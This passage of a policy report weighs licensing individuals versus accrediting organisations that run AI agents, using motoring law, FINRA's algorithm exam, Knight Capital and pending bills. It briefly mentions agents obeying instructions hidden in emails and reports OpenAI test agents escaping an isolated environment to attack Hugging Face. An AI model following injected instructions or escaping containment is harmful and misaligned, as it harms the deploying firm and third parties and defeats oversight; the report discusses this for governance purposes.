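# Should People Need a Licence to Run Powerful AI Agents?

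## What licensing an operator means, and who operates an AI agent

Operator licensing means controlling a hazardous activity by testing or vetting the people who carry it out, as governments do with drivers and pilots. For other hazards, governments regulate the machine instead of its user. Anyone can use a microwave oven without passing a test, for example, because the safeguards are built into it. AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code, sending messages or spending money. They could be regulated in either way. Governments could license the individuals who run agents, accredit the organisations that deploy them, leave AI companies to vet their own customers, or approve the agent itself and let anyone run it. They could also license no one and rely on liability and existing law.

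An agent is a language model with software that lets it split a goal into smaller tasks, store information for later, and use other programs such as a browser, a database or a payment system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) identifies this use of outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. It adds that an agent carries out intermediate steps without a human approving each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan to the results. An agent can therefore do more harm than a chatbot. It can run a phishing campaign, for example, rather than just explain how to run one, as the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) points out in *Governing AI Agents*. AutoGPT, a prominent early agent, could order takeaway food and make phone calls, though not very reliably. By late 2026 agents, working alone or in large teams,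 often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also do routine office jobs, such as looking up a customer's order history and issuing a refund, or reading an invoice, matching it to a purchase order and triggering the payment.

### Five kinds of permission

| Term | Meaning | Example from the road |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | An entry on a list that ties an activity to a named person or body, with no test of competence | The registered keeper of a car |
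| Certification | A third party's statement that someone has met a standard; voluntary unless a law or contract demands it | A certificate from an advanced driving course |
| Licence | Permission without which an activity is unlawful, and which an authority can withdraw | A driving licence |
| Accreditation | Approval of an organisation, based on its staff, procedures and controls | The permission a haulage firm needs to run lorries |
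| Product approval | Permission for a machine, model or agent design, whoever runs it | Approval of a type of car |

Laws use these words loosely. The National Governors Association, in *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), sorts American rules by what they reserve. A licence reserves both the job title and the work for people who hold it, and a certification reserves only the title. Registration can also be compulsory, but it involves no test. People give the state their name, address and a description of their services, and may then start. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics makes the same distinction between a licence, which the law requires, and a certification, which it does not.

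A credential's name can hide whether people need it to do the work. A "certified nurse aide" in an American nursing home needs the certificate to work there, so the certificate is in effect a licence. A compulsory "agent operator certificate" would be one too. The meaning of "accreditation" also varies. The labour economist Morris Kleiner, in *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation* (2017), treats it as another word for certifying an individual practitioner, but here it applies only to organisations.

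A car on a British road normally needs three of the five at once. Its manufacturer obtains type approval, which covers a type of vehicle rather than each vehicle. According to the government's guidance on *Vehicle approval*, manufacturers need this approval to sell or register cars in Great Britain. The car also has a registered keeper, who is responsible for registering and taxing it and who may not be the owner, as Auto Express notes in *What is a V5C*. The driver needs a licence for that class of vehicle. Under section 87, in the part of the law headed *Part III Licensing of drivers of vehicles*, it is an offence to drive without one or to cause or permit somebody else to do so.

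Vehicle approval covers whether the brakes work, and a driving licence covers whether the driver can use them. Registration checks neither, but it gives the police a name to start from. Under section 172 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a vehicle's keeper must, when the police ask, give information about who was driving at the time of an alleged offence. The keeper can be a company. If the company says it doesn't know who was driving, it must show that it could not have found out with reasonable diligence, that it kept no record of who drove, and that keeping no record was reasonable. In practice, registering vehicles gives firms a reason to record who drives them. A similar system could work for AI agents without requiring anyone to sit an exam.

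When does an activity call for a full licence? The National Governors Association quotes four conditions from Nebraska's code:

- The work could do the public enough harm to justify restricting entry.
- Practitioners are highly independent and nobody can supervise them closely.
- The law can define the work clearly enough to tell it apart from other regulated work.
- The acts involved are not mostly things that the general public does anyway.

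Running an agent that can move money plausibly meets the first condition. The second holds for somebody working alone at home and less clearly for an employee with a manager. The last two are harder to meet, because typing an instruction in plain English is a very ordinary act, and people may use the same text box to ask for advice and to set an agent to work. The difference is in what the system has access to. A licence that met Nebraska's conditions would therefore probably have to cover particular permissions, such as making payments or altering other people's records, and not the general use of AI.

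### Who operates an agent?

The driver of a car starts the engine, chooses the route and can brake. With an AI agent, up to four parties share those functions. A developer trains the model. A second company may write the surrounding software and choose the default settings. A deploying organisation (a firm or public body) runs the agent in its own name, and a person types the task.

The law has not settled on names for all the parties involved in running an agent. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", and Nannini and colleagues explain that the provider of the model, the provider of the agent built on it and the deployer can be three legal entities, each with its own duties. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a joint body of four UK regulators, describes the same split as a "many hands problem". The forum is firm that an agent's autonomy does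 not reduce an organisation's responsibility for obeying the law.

In this report, an operator is the person or organisation that starts an agent, sets its task and permissions, and can stop it. An individual operator is one person in that role, at work or privately. Elsewhere, Operator is the name of OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, and the DRCF uses the word for a level of autonomy in the software.

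Kolt gives the fullest account of why the role is difficult. He treats an AI agent as a delegate and draws on the economics of delegation and the common law of agency, which both concern a "principal" who hands work to someone else. He uses the law as an analogy, since the standard summary of American agency law, which he quotes, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The principal's basic problem is having less information than the delegate. Before the task starts, a user may be unable to tell whether a general-purpose assistant can handle a specialised business job. Afterwards, the user may be unable to tell whether the agent did it well, especially when the goal is hard to measure.

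A second difficulty is that instructions always leave gaps. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't specify which website to use, which customers to approach or what marketing is acceptable, so the agent has to decide. Close supervision is difficult because agents can work faster and on a larger scale than a human can follow, and it uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. Kolt also notes that when human delegates cause harm, the reason is typically their motives, while AI agents that cause harm often do so because they meet a situation unlike those in their training and handle it badly.

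Licensing could probably remedy some of this ignorance, since operators can learn to try an agent on dummy records first, grant narrow permissions and spell out the exceptions. But no course can teach them how an agent will behave in a setting where nobody has tried it. Kolt mostly proposes other remedies: agents that take account of people other than their users, identifiers and activity logs, and liability. In assigning liability, he favours considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

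He also passes on the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that if liability depends on how closely someone controls an agent, people can escape it by controlling the agent less. A licensing rule could have the same flaw, which is a reason to define the operator as whoever can stop the agent, whether or not that person is paying attention.

### The ten-person firm

Suppose a firm of ten people gives an agent write access to its customer database and a payment account. The owner signs the contract. The office manager connects the two accounts and chooses the permissions. The bookkeeper then tells the agent to clear the backlog of refunds and merge duplicate customer records. Within hours, without anyone intending harm, the agent has merged several hundred pairs of customers who share only a surname and paid many of the refunds to the wrong people.

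The bookkeeper started the agent and set the task but didn't choose its permissions. The office manager chose them and was out that morning. The owner could have cancelled the arrangement but has no idea how it works. The company that packaged the agent decided whether a person must approve refunds by default. That company may be able to switch the agent off remotely, as may the developer if the model runs on its servers, but neither set the task. If the agent had created other agents to share the work, as even AutoGPT could, the bookkeeper would not have started all of them directly. If the office manager had scheduled the job to run every night, each run would have started without anyone typing an instruction.

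Only the firm meets every part of the definition of an operator, and it is also the deploying organisation. Within the firm, several people share the operator's role, so a law that licensed individuals would have to decide which part of that role requires a licence. Licensing only the bookkeeper would not correct the over-generous permissions, and licensing only the office manager would not address the careless instruction. Licensing everyone who works with the agent would require a good part of a ten-person firm to study for an exam.

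A possible solution, based on motoring law, is to make one named licence holder responsible for each agent's task and permissions. The firm would commit an offence if it let anyone else run the agent, as an employer does by letting an unlicensed person drive. A firm this small might not have a suitable person, though.

### An estimate for accidents

An accident here means harm the operator did not intend, and misuse means harm the operator intended. The merged customer records are an accident, and so is the harm done when an outsider hides instructions in an email and the firm's agent follows them. Only the outsider is a criminal in that case, and tighter permissions might have prevented the loss.

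For accidents, a rough estimate of what a licence could achieve has three factors:

reduction in accidents = operator share × licence effect × coverage

The operator share is the fraction of accidental harm that better operators could have prevented. The licence effect is the fraction of that preventable harm that a licence removes among its holders. Coverage is the fraction of preventable harm that comes from operators the licence reaches.

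Suppose, with invented numbers, that accidents cause £100 of harm and the operator share is 0.4, so better operators could have prevented £40 of it. If coverage is 0.6, £24 of that £40 comes from people who hold the licence. If the licence effect is 0.25, the licence removes a quarter of the £24, which is £6. The total reduction in accidental harm is therefore 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.06, or 6%.

Because the factors multiply, the result cannot exceed the smallest of them. A course that removed every preventable accident among licence holders would still raise the invented figure only to 24%. Perfect coverage with the original course would raise it to 10%.

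Each factor is also easy to misread. Coverage is a share of preventable harm rather than of operators, so if nine operators in ten hold a licence but the tenth causes half of the preventable harm, coverage is 0.5. The licence effect is easy to overstate because careful people may be the first to apply. Comparing people with and without a licence would then count caution they already had as an effect of the licence.

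The share of accidents caused by operators depends on the product as well as the people. If the packaging company makes its agent wait for a person to approve each payment, some careless instructions will no longer cause losses, and a licence will have fewer losses to prevent. Better agents could raise the operators' share, because when agents make few mistakes of their own, a larger proportion of the remaining accidents may come from bad instructions. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

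The estimate doesn't account for the possibility that a licence could put people off using agents altogether, which would reduce accidents but also lose the benefits of that use. It also leaves out the possibility that licensed operators might feel confident enough to grant agents wider permissions. Whether 6% is good or bad depends on the cost of the scheme and the size of the losses. It would hardly justify an exam to prevent a few misdirected refunds, but it might if the losses were rare and very large.

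### Deliberate misuse

Suppose the bookkeeper uses the same agent to invent refunds and send them to a friend. The three-factor estimate does not apply, because lack of skill did not cause the loss. A course in managing agents might even make the bookkeeper better at committing the fraud.

A licence works against misuse by refusing some people and by tying an agent's actions to a named person. Refusal prevents harm only if the check identifies the people who would misuse an agent and they cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. That is doubtful where they can download an open-weight model, which runs without the developer's involvement. Tying actions to a name may deter some people, and it may help investigators stop others before the losses grow.

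A separate estimate for misuse would therefore add the share of deliberate harm prevented by turning away people who then find no substitute to the share that traceability prevents among everyone else. A bookkeeper with a clean record would pass most checks, so in the ten-person firm nearly all the prevention would have to come from tracing, which needs no test of competence. A plain register of who runs which agent would do almost nothing to prevent the botched refunds, but it might do a good deal to prevent the invented ones.

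## The case for licensing individuals who run powerful agents

Supporters of individual licences want operators to show they can run an agent safely before they run one on real accounts. They hope this would prevent mistakes like the botched refunds.

The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (1980), in *Licensing Parents*, drew a general rule from the way governments treat drivers and doctors, and then argued that it applied to parents as well. His rule has three conditions:

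1. The activity can harm other people.
2. Doing it safely takes competence.
3. A moderately reliable procedure exists for finding out who has that competence.

LaFollette thought licensing an activity was desirable in theory if it met the first two conditions, and that the state ought to license it if it also met the third.

He did not ask for a perfect test. Some good drivers fail because they freeze in front of an examiner, and some bad ones pass because they are lucky or because the test doesn't measure their sense of responsibility. He accepted those mistakes to keep the worst drivers off the road. He also accepted refusing someone a licence even when it badly disrupts their life, as long as the harm at stake is much greater and the person can easily apply again. But he thought that if a procedure is faulty enough, the state should stop licensing the activity until it has a better one.

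### Do agents meet the conditions?

The first condition resembles Nebraska's, and an agent that can make payments or alter records meets it easily. An agent that only reads and summarises documents is much less dangerous, so a licence for using it would be hard to justify.

The second is harder to judge. People plausibly differ in how well they set up an agent and how soon they notice something going wrong, but a well-designed product can make some of that skill unnecessary. The case for a licence therefore depends mostly on how large the operator share is, which only evidence can show.

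The third condition is the weakest at present. A written exam can show that a candidate knows to grant narrow permissions, but not that she will do so under pressure from a backlog of refunds. In a practical exam, which would be closer to a driving test, the examiner could give the candidate a simulated firm, an agent with too much access and an email containing hidden instructions, then watch what she restricts and when she intervenes. This would be fairly cheap to build because everything in it is software. It would be harder to mark, because the same agent can respond differently to the same instruction, and a careful candidate could do badly by chance.

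Even a good practical exam would need evidence that people who pass it cause fewer accidents. To support licensing parents, LaFollette could cite a short questionnaire from Nashville General Hospital. It placed 20% of those interviewed in a risk group, and a year later serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as among low-risk parents. The two detailed proposals for licensing users of AI contain no comparable evidence.

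### Two designs for a licence

The earlier proposal, for an "AI driver's licence", dates from when GPT-4o was among the leading models. RealistSec wrote the later one, *The Autonomous License Compact*, out of alarm at the early security failures of OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

| | AI driver's licence | Autonomous License Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Users of "advanced AI systems", provisionally those in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act | Anyone who puts an autonomous agent into real use; learners can work in a test environment without one |
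| Study and exam | A course on technical and ethical matters with an exam, taking 5 to 12 hours in all | An exam on liability, types of harm, permissions, kill switches and agents that create other agents |
| Classes | One | One for individuals, with separate permits for companies |
| Checks on the person | Identity, but no background check | Identity |
| How long it lasts | Permanently | Until a regulator or AI company revokes it |
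| Who sets the standard | An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | A mixed group of AI experts, lawyers, consumer specialists and ethicists |
| Who gives the exam | Independent organisations, which governments audit | AI companies |
| Who turns away the unlicensed | The company supplying the AI system | The AI company, automatically, when an agent connects to its model |

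The proposed AI driver's licence is deliberately light. The course would be cheap, and perhaps free at first, so that people have little reason to evade it. There would be a single class of licence, because types of AI come and go so quickly that the equivalent of a lorry licence might soon be obsolete. Its proposers believe background checks work for guns, but left them out because they would be slow, expensive and unpopular. The licence is modelled on an online research ethics course that many researchers already take. Anyone who wants patient records from PhysioNet, a medical database, must first pass that course, and no government is involved.

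The licence would be enforced by requiring companies that supply advanced systems to check for it and refuse customers without one. Both company and customer would face penalties for breaking the rule. The proposers think checking licences would add little work in China, where providers already have to check users' names.

Two of the proposers' choices look like mistakes. The first is using the AI Act's high-risk category, which depends mostly on what a system is for. It could leave out a general-purpose agent with access to a firm's bank account, even though it covers a simple program for ranking CVs. The second is letting issuers compete for candidates. The proposers expect the cheapest and most convenient issuers to attract the most candidates, which they welcome because it would spread the licence quickly. But this gives every issuer a reason to set an easy exam, and government auditors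 would have to catch the ones that did.

RealistSec proposes a licence that would bring benefits as well as restrictions. Licensed users would get more capable agents with fewer safeguards, and AI companies would get legal protection from claims over what those users' agents do. Each agent would need fresh permission from the AI company every 15 minutes, so it would lose access to its model within that time if a regulator revoked its user's licence. Any simple script the agent had already started could keep running.

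This remote shut-off is probably the best idea in either proposal, but it doesn't depend on the exam. A key tied to a registered name would work just as well. The bargain itself is riskier, because if the exam were poor, the scheme would still remove safeguards for everyone who passed, and AI companies would have less financial reason to restore them. Unlike a bad driving test, which does little good, a bad exam of this sort could increase the number of accidents.

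RealistSec has a sensible answer for small firms. Junior staff could build and test agents freely, and one licensed person would approve each agent before it had access to real accounts.

Calls for a "digital driver's license" can be much broader. Psychology Today's *Do We Need a Driver's License to Use AI?* proposes one for all AI users, covering "human literacy", such as critical thinking and ethical reasoning, and "algorithmic literacy", such as knowing that AI systems make things up. These skills would fit a school curriculum better than a legal permit, because most AI users aren't doing anything that could seriously harm others. The article's historical example also supports a different policy. It presents driver's licences as America's answer to the road deaths of 1966, but that year's law set safety standards for vehicles, and states had been licensing drivers for decades.

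### The exam for people who build trading algorithms

The closest existing model comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulating body for American brokerage firms. It requires the people behind trading algorithms to register and pass an exam. The rule took effect on 30 January 2017, according to Mondaq's *FINRA to Expand Registration Requirements for Developers of Algorithmic Trading Strategies*. FINRA calls this registration, but it is really a licence, because people can't lawfully do the work without passing the exam.

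FINRA set out its reasons in a notice in the Federal Register (2016). Algorithms had made manipulative trades and possibly broken securities law in other ways. Typical faults included failing to check that orders were accurate, flooding the market with messages and failing to mark short sales. Human traders already had to pass an exam on the rules, but the programmers who wrote the trading algorithms often did not. FINRA was concerned that some programmers could say they had no duty to know the rules.

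The rule's scope would suit agents well. It covers programs that can send orders to the market by themselves, but not programs that only suggest trades. The people who must register are those primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing the algorithm, and those who supervise that work from day to day. If a head trader specifies a strategy and a lead developer oversees the coding, both must register, but junior programmers need not. Each firm identifies which of its people are responsible.

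FINRA also dealt with firms that buy an algorithm and leave it unchanged. Nobody at such a firm counts as the designer, but the employee who monitors the algorithm's performance must still register. Most businesses that use AI agents probably buy them too, so a licence for agent operators would need a similar provision.

Candidates take the Series 57, the same exam that human traders take, and must complete continuing education. FINRA can also discipline the people it registers if their algorithms break the rules, as the National Law Review explains.

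In its notice, FINRA expected better education to prevent some misconduct but did not estimate how much. It asked firms how many employees the rule would cover and what compliance would cost, but nobody supplied figures. The rule shows that a regulator can define the responsible person inside a complicated firm and make that person sit an exam, but it doesn't show how much licensing helps.

Susquehanna, a trading firm, told FINRA that the exam wouldn't prevent bad trades. It argued that robust controls on the systems would do more, and that good developers would avoid firms where they had to register, leaving less qualified people to write the algorithms. FINRA replied that an algorithm can work as its designer intended and still break the law, if the designer didn't know what the law required. This is a good answer for securities rules, and it would also apply to an operator who doesn't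 know that privacy law forbids what she has told her agent to do. It is less persuasive when the agent does something nobody asked for.

FINRA's 2026 publications address AI agents without extending the exam. In January Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, used *Emerging Trend in GenAI* to describe agents that devise and carry out trading strategies. He warned that agents might exceed the authority their users meant to give them and that their reasoning could be hard to trace. He announced no new requirements and reminded firms that the existing rules still apply. The controls FINRA suggested in December all apply to the agent or the firm. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), it suggested that firms give agents narrow access, keep them away from trading and payment systems, log what they do and decide who has authority to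 shut them down.

An agent that sends orders by itself appears to fit FINRA's 2016 definition of an algorithm, so the people responsible for it at a brokerage may already need the exam. Private investors don't need it, because the rule covers only people associated with FINRA's member firms. Politicians have begun to worry about this gap. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that lawmakers questioned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after the brokerage Robinhood introduced AI trading tools. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that the questions came from Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee and also concerned the accountability of AI developers.

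### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake that took 45 minutes to stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the fullest account.

Knight had been installing new code on eight servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. After a later change, that function no longer stopped when an order was complete. A technician forgot to update one of the servers. When the market opened, the switch turned on the old function there, and the server kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that had already been filled. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

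Knight's staff had chances to prevent or limit the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up, but their monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on the old function on those servers too.

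Knight's software was far simpler than an AI agent, but anyone who runs an agent would recognise the errors. Somebody left an old capability switched on, nobody read the warnings, and the people in charge had no clear instructions for disconnecting the system. The case is good evidence that fast automated systems can turn a small human mistake into an enormous loss.

This case is weaker evidence for licensing individuals. FINRA's later rule does cover software that splits orders in this way, but it exempts staff who only install a finished algorithm, so the technician would not have needed to pass the exam. FINRA chose the exam to teach securities rules, and knowing those would not have helped anyone notice a missed server. A registered lead developer might have insisted on a second check, but the rule would not have required one.

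The SEC blamed Knight's controls, finding that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight also had no automatic cut-off for trading that exceeded its financial limits. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under a rule that requires such controls. An exam for agent operators could teach people to double-check their work and set automatic limits. But people who have passed an exam still overlook things, and only the firm can ensure that someone else checks their work.

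### Objections and replies

A fraudster can also pass an exam, which is a particular problem for the AI driver's licence because its proposers present it mainly as a defence against misuse. They reply that it would be one of several layers of protection, each covering for the weaknesses of the others. But each layer still has to stop some misuse, and a short ethics course is unlikely to stop someone who has already decided to steal. RealistSec admits that deliberate misuse would continue, and relies on identity checks to stop people who lose a licence from opening a new account.

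LaFollette's own scheme could better answer this objection because it would test temperament as well as knowledge, using existing psychological tests to identify people who are prone to violence or easily frustrated. The AI proposals leave out temperament, so their exam is only a safeguard against accidents. Leaving it out may be wise, because such tests would be intrusive and it isn't obvious which traits would predict fraud with an agent.

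A syllabus can also go out of date within months. Someone who earned a permanent AI driver's licence when GPT-4o was current could lawfully run a team of agents in late 2026 without having studied anything about them. The proposers concede that the licence might need an expiry date. RealistSec would partly address the problem by testing people on principles instead of particular products. The advice to grant narrow permissions and know how to stop the system was sound in 2012 and still is, but people can easily learn advice that general and then ignore it.

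FINRA has a better solution, which is to revise the exam regularly and require continuing education. But with a million operators, a course of 5 to 12 hours would take 5 to 12 million hours in total, and an annual repeat would take that many hours every year.

The most serious objection is that committees might test the wrong things. One critic of the AI driver's licence predicted that it would make people follow arbitrary rules written by committees and pressure groups, and that it would mainly be used to hold back competitors. LaFollette responds to the problem of unfair examiners by saying that candidates can appeal or retake the test with someone else, but a second examiner doesn't help if the questions are bad. RealistSec points out that financial regulators already maintain comparable exams for investors, which shows that a regulator can run such an exam but not that the questions predict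 anything.

Past attempts to license software engineers are discouraging. Hadley (2022) recounts in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* that Texas began licensing them in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, opposed licensing as premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable. A national exam followed in 2013 and closed in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Hadley partly blames generous exemptions and weak enforcement, which a compulsory check by AI companies could avoid. Making the exam compulsory would increase the number of candidates, but it could still test the wrong things.

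LaFollette proposed giving prospective parents a set of tests and following them for years to see which results predicted abuse. Operators would be much easier to follow than parents, because agents can log everything they do. A regulator could offer a voluntary exam for a year, compare candidates' answers with what their agents later did, and keep only the questions that careful operators answered differently from careless ones. If there were no such questions, then by LaFollette's own limit the state should not require the exam.

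## The case for accrediting organisations that deploy agents

No single employee could have fixed everything that went wrong at Knight Capital, but the firm could have. Supporters of accreditation therefore want a regulator to approve the organisation instead of licensing each employee.

The main argument for accrediting organisations is that they make most of the decisions that determine how much damage an agent can do. In the ten-person firm, the bookkeeper chose only the wording of the task. The firm chose to connect a payment account, and it decided who would watch the agent and what records to keep. An exam might teach the bookkeeper to object to those decisions, but she couldn't change them herself. The operator share is therefore at least as large for a whole firm as for any one employee, because the firm's share includes everything that anyone there could have done.

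Organisations also remain when employees leave. If a licensed bookkeeper resigns, she takes her licence with her, but the agent task that the office manager scheduled still runs every night. An accreditor can return a year later and ask who took over from her.

A firm usually has more money than its bookkeeper, and it has records and systems that a regulator can inspect. The same organisation often meets both of Kolt's tests for liability, because it could have prevented the harm and has the resources to put it right. Inspection is also cheaper per person, because one visit can cover a firm where hundreds of people use agents. But a small company can close and leave its debts unpaid, so an accreditor might have to require insurance.

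### What an accreditor would examine

Suppose an accreditor visits the ten-person firm before it connects the agent to the payment account. She would probably begin by asking for a list of every agent the firm runs and every account each one can reach, because a firm can't control an agent it has forgotten about. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine puts such an inventory first in its advice to companies, followed by contracts with suppliers, narrow permissions and a plan for incidents.

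She would then ask the firm to name a responsible person. The owner, the office manager and the bookkeeper could each plausibly say it was one of the others. The firm would have to choose one, probably the office manager, and give her the authority to refuse a task. It would also need a deputy, because the office manager was out on the morning of the botched refunds.

Permission limits are probably the most valuable item, because they still work when everyone is careless. The accreditor could ask for a cap on each refund and on the daily total. She could also ask that when two customer records share only a surname, the agent suggest the merge and leave a person to do it. According to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, a British review of AI in consumer finance applied the same idea to private customers, recommending that they be able to give agents "bounded, revocable, verifiable authority".

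A written stop procedure is easy to produce and may not work. The accreditor could run the agent on dummy records and time how long the bookkeeper takes to stop it. Stopping it properly means cancelling the scheduled runs, halting any other agents it has created and cutting off its access to the payment account. A rehearsal might have kept Knight's technicians from removing the wrong code.

Logs should show what the agent did, who told it to and which permission it used. With a good log, the firm could list the customer records that were wrongly merged and separate them. Logs are less useful for finding out why an agent acted as it did. The law professor Ellen Goodman points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that reliable explanations of an agent's actions are not yet available, and that when several agents interact it may be impossible to trace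 a bad result to one of them. An accreditor should therefore check the record of actions and give little weight to the agent's own account of its reasons.

The firm would also need a rule on what counts as an incident and whom to tell. Wrongly merging several hundred customers' records would count, and the firm would need to tell both the customers and the company that packaged the agent. A regulator who received reports from a thousand firms could spot a fault that each firm had seen only once. But firms will hide mistakes if they lose their accreditation for reporting them, so the scheme would have to treat prompt reports leniently.

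Staff competence comes last because the other items reduce the need for it. The accreditor could give the responsible person the sort of practical exam described earlier and ask the rest of the staff only to show that they know the limits and can stop the agent.

### Whom the proposals and rules bind

No law or proposal covers this whole list for ordinary firms. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes three licences for the AI industry. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a score to decide whether an AI system may operate in a particular setting. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create a federal register of those who provide agents to consumers. The other rows of the table list existing laws.

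| Scheme | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's licences | AI developers, cloud companies and data centres | Training a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations; running computers that exceed 10¹⁷ calculations a second; building an application on a licensed model | Proposal |
| Deployment authorisation score | Whoever wants to run the AI system | Each use in a given field and country | Proposal |
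| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Providers of agents that act for consumers, including people who run their own | Access to an online platform with over 50 million US customers | Before a Senate committee |
| UK financial authorisation | Businesses that provide regulated financial services | An agent that carries out a regulated activity, such as a payment service | In force |
| California's professional licensing | Businesses that use AI for licensed work | Work that the law reserves to a profession | In force |
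| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk AI | Use in a listed area, such as recruitment, or in certain products | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations that supply AI or use it at work | Any AI system | In force, in a weaker form |

ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to prevent human extinction and other catastrophes, so its proposed licences would apply mainly to the companies that build and host the largest models. Its application licence comes closest to covering agents. The company that packaged the refund agent might need one, but approval would be automatic unless it had significantly increased the model's capabilities. The ten-person firm would not need a licence. ControlAI would also let the regulator forbid AI systems from reaching outside networks, even with permission, if it judged the extent of that access unsafe.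 This could restrict many agents, but the rule would apply to the product rather than the organisation deploying it.

Saparning's score is closer to accreditation because it takes account of how an organisation uses the system. He describes a deployment by its model, data, possible actions, human oversight, shutdown controls and intended use. An assessor would give it five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment (how well its behaviour fits human goals and rules), externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. For dangerous uses, the default rule is:

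approve only if every score ≥ the threshold for that field and country

Suppose every threshold is 60 and the refund agent scores 80, 75, 90, 40 and 85. It averages 74 but fails because its control score is only 40. This is sensible because good records don't make up for a missing off switch. The assessor could instead approve the agent on conditions, such as a human veto over payments, and withdraw the certificate after a serious incident.

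However, the formula is flawed as written. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. The scales for risk and externality would have to be reversed. Measuring alignment out of 100 is a harder problem, because there is no agreed test for it.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Mark Warner published in draft in June and introduced on 21 July, is mostly about competition. It would require large platforms to let customers use agents from other companies. Under the June draft, a provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before its agents could use a platform's special interface. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, but it or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate them. The agents would have to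 keep real-time records and act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person". The FTC could remove providers that broke these duties from the register.

This goes beyond registration, because the FTC would check providers and could remove them. *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from Senator Mark Warner's office, says the aim is to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, and gives an app used by Cambridge Analytica as an example. The bill would not cover the ten-person firm, whose agent works on the firm's own records. But the U.S. Senate draft counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so somebody who built a shopping agent at home would have to register with a federal agency. They might avoid this by letting the agent use an ordinary web browser, which Davis Wright Tremaine says the bill does not address.

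When he introduced the bill, Warner cited an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broken into part of Hugging Face's systems. The research organisation METR found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. A register of consumer agents would not have covered them. The attack is better evidence for inspecting how organisations contain their agents than for such a register, and it shows that a rich and expert organisation can fail to contain them.

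Goodman raises a different worry, that the FTC may not be independent enough to run the register. In 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. Any accreditor would face a similar problem, because the power to stop a firm from using agents could also be used to punish it for other reasons.

In Britain, businesses already need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to provide regulated financial services. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers banks, technology companies and social media platforms. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains that authorisation becomes a pressing question when an agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, rather than only giving information. A business that needs authorisation cannot avoid it by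 calling itself a technology provider.

The FCA's expectations of authorised firms resemble the accreditor's list. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), firms must show that they understand how autonomous their systems are, what risks those systems create and which controls would manage the risks in real time. The firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplied the AI. On 30 November the FCA also outlined good and poor practice and called for clear limits on agents, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

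The FCA relies on its existing regulations for AI and does not plan extra ones. It therefore matters which services fall under FCA authorisation, because customers of other services have less protection. *The Mills Review*, from the FCA, found that around 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, with limited awareness that they would have no formal route to redress. The ten-person firm probably falls outside authorisation too, since refunding its own customers is not a financial service.

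California also applies existing rules to new technology. In *Ensuring New Technologies Benefit All Californians*, Rohit Chopra (2026) announced that the state's new Business and Consumer Services Agency, which he leads, would examine whether businesses were using technology to practise medicine or another profession without a licence. In November he said "There is no AI exception" and that the agency was considering court action, according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026). The agency has a wide reach, since it houses the state's financial regulator and dozens of other boards, as Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026) notes.

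A more specific California law has, since January 2026, barred businesses from letting people believe that an AI system's health advice comes from a licensed professional when it does not, according to the California Board of Psychology. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 4999.9* lets licensing boards enforce the rules on professional titles against whoever develops or deploys the system. That law covers misleading descriptions, while Chopra's position covers the work itself. They stop a clinic from replacing a doctor with an unlicensed agent, but neither requires any skill in running agents or applies to a firm that merges customer records.

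### The EU's duties on deployers

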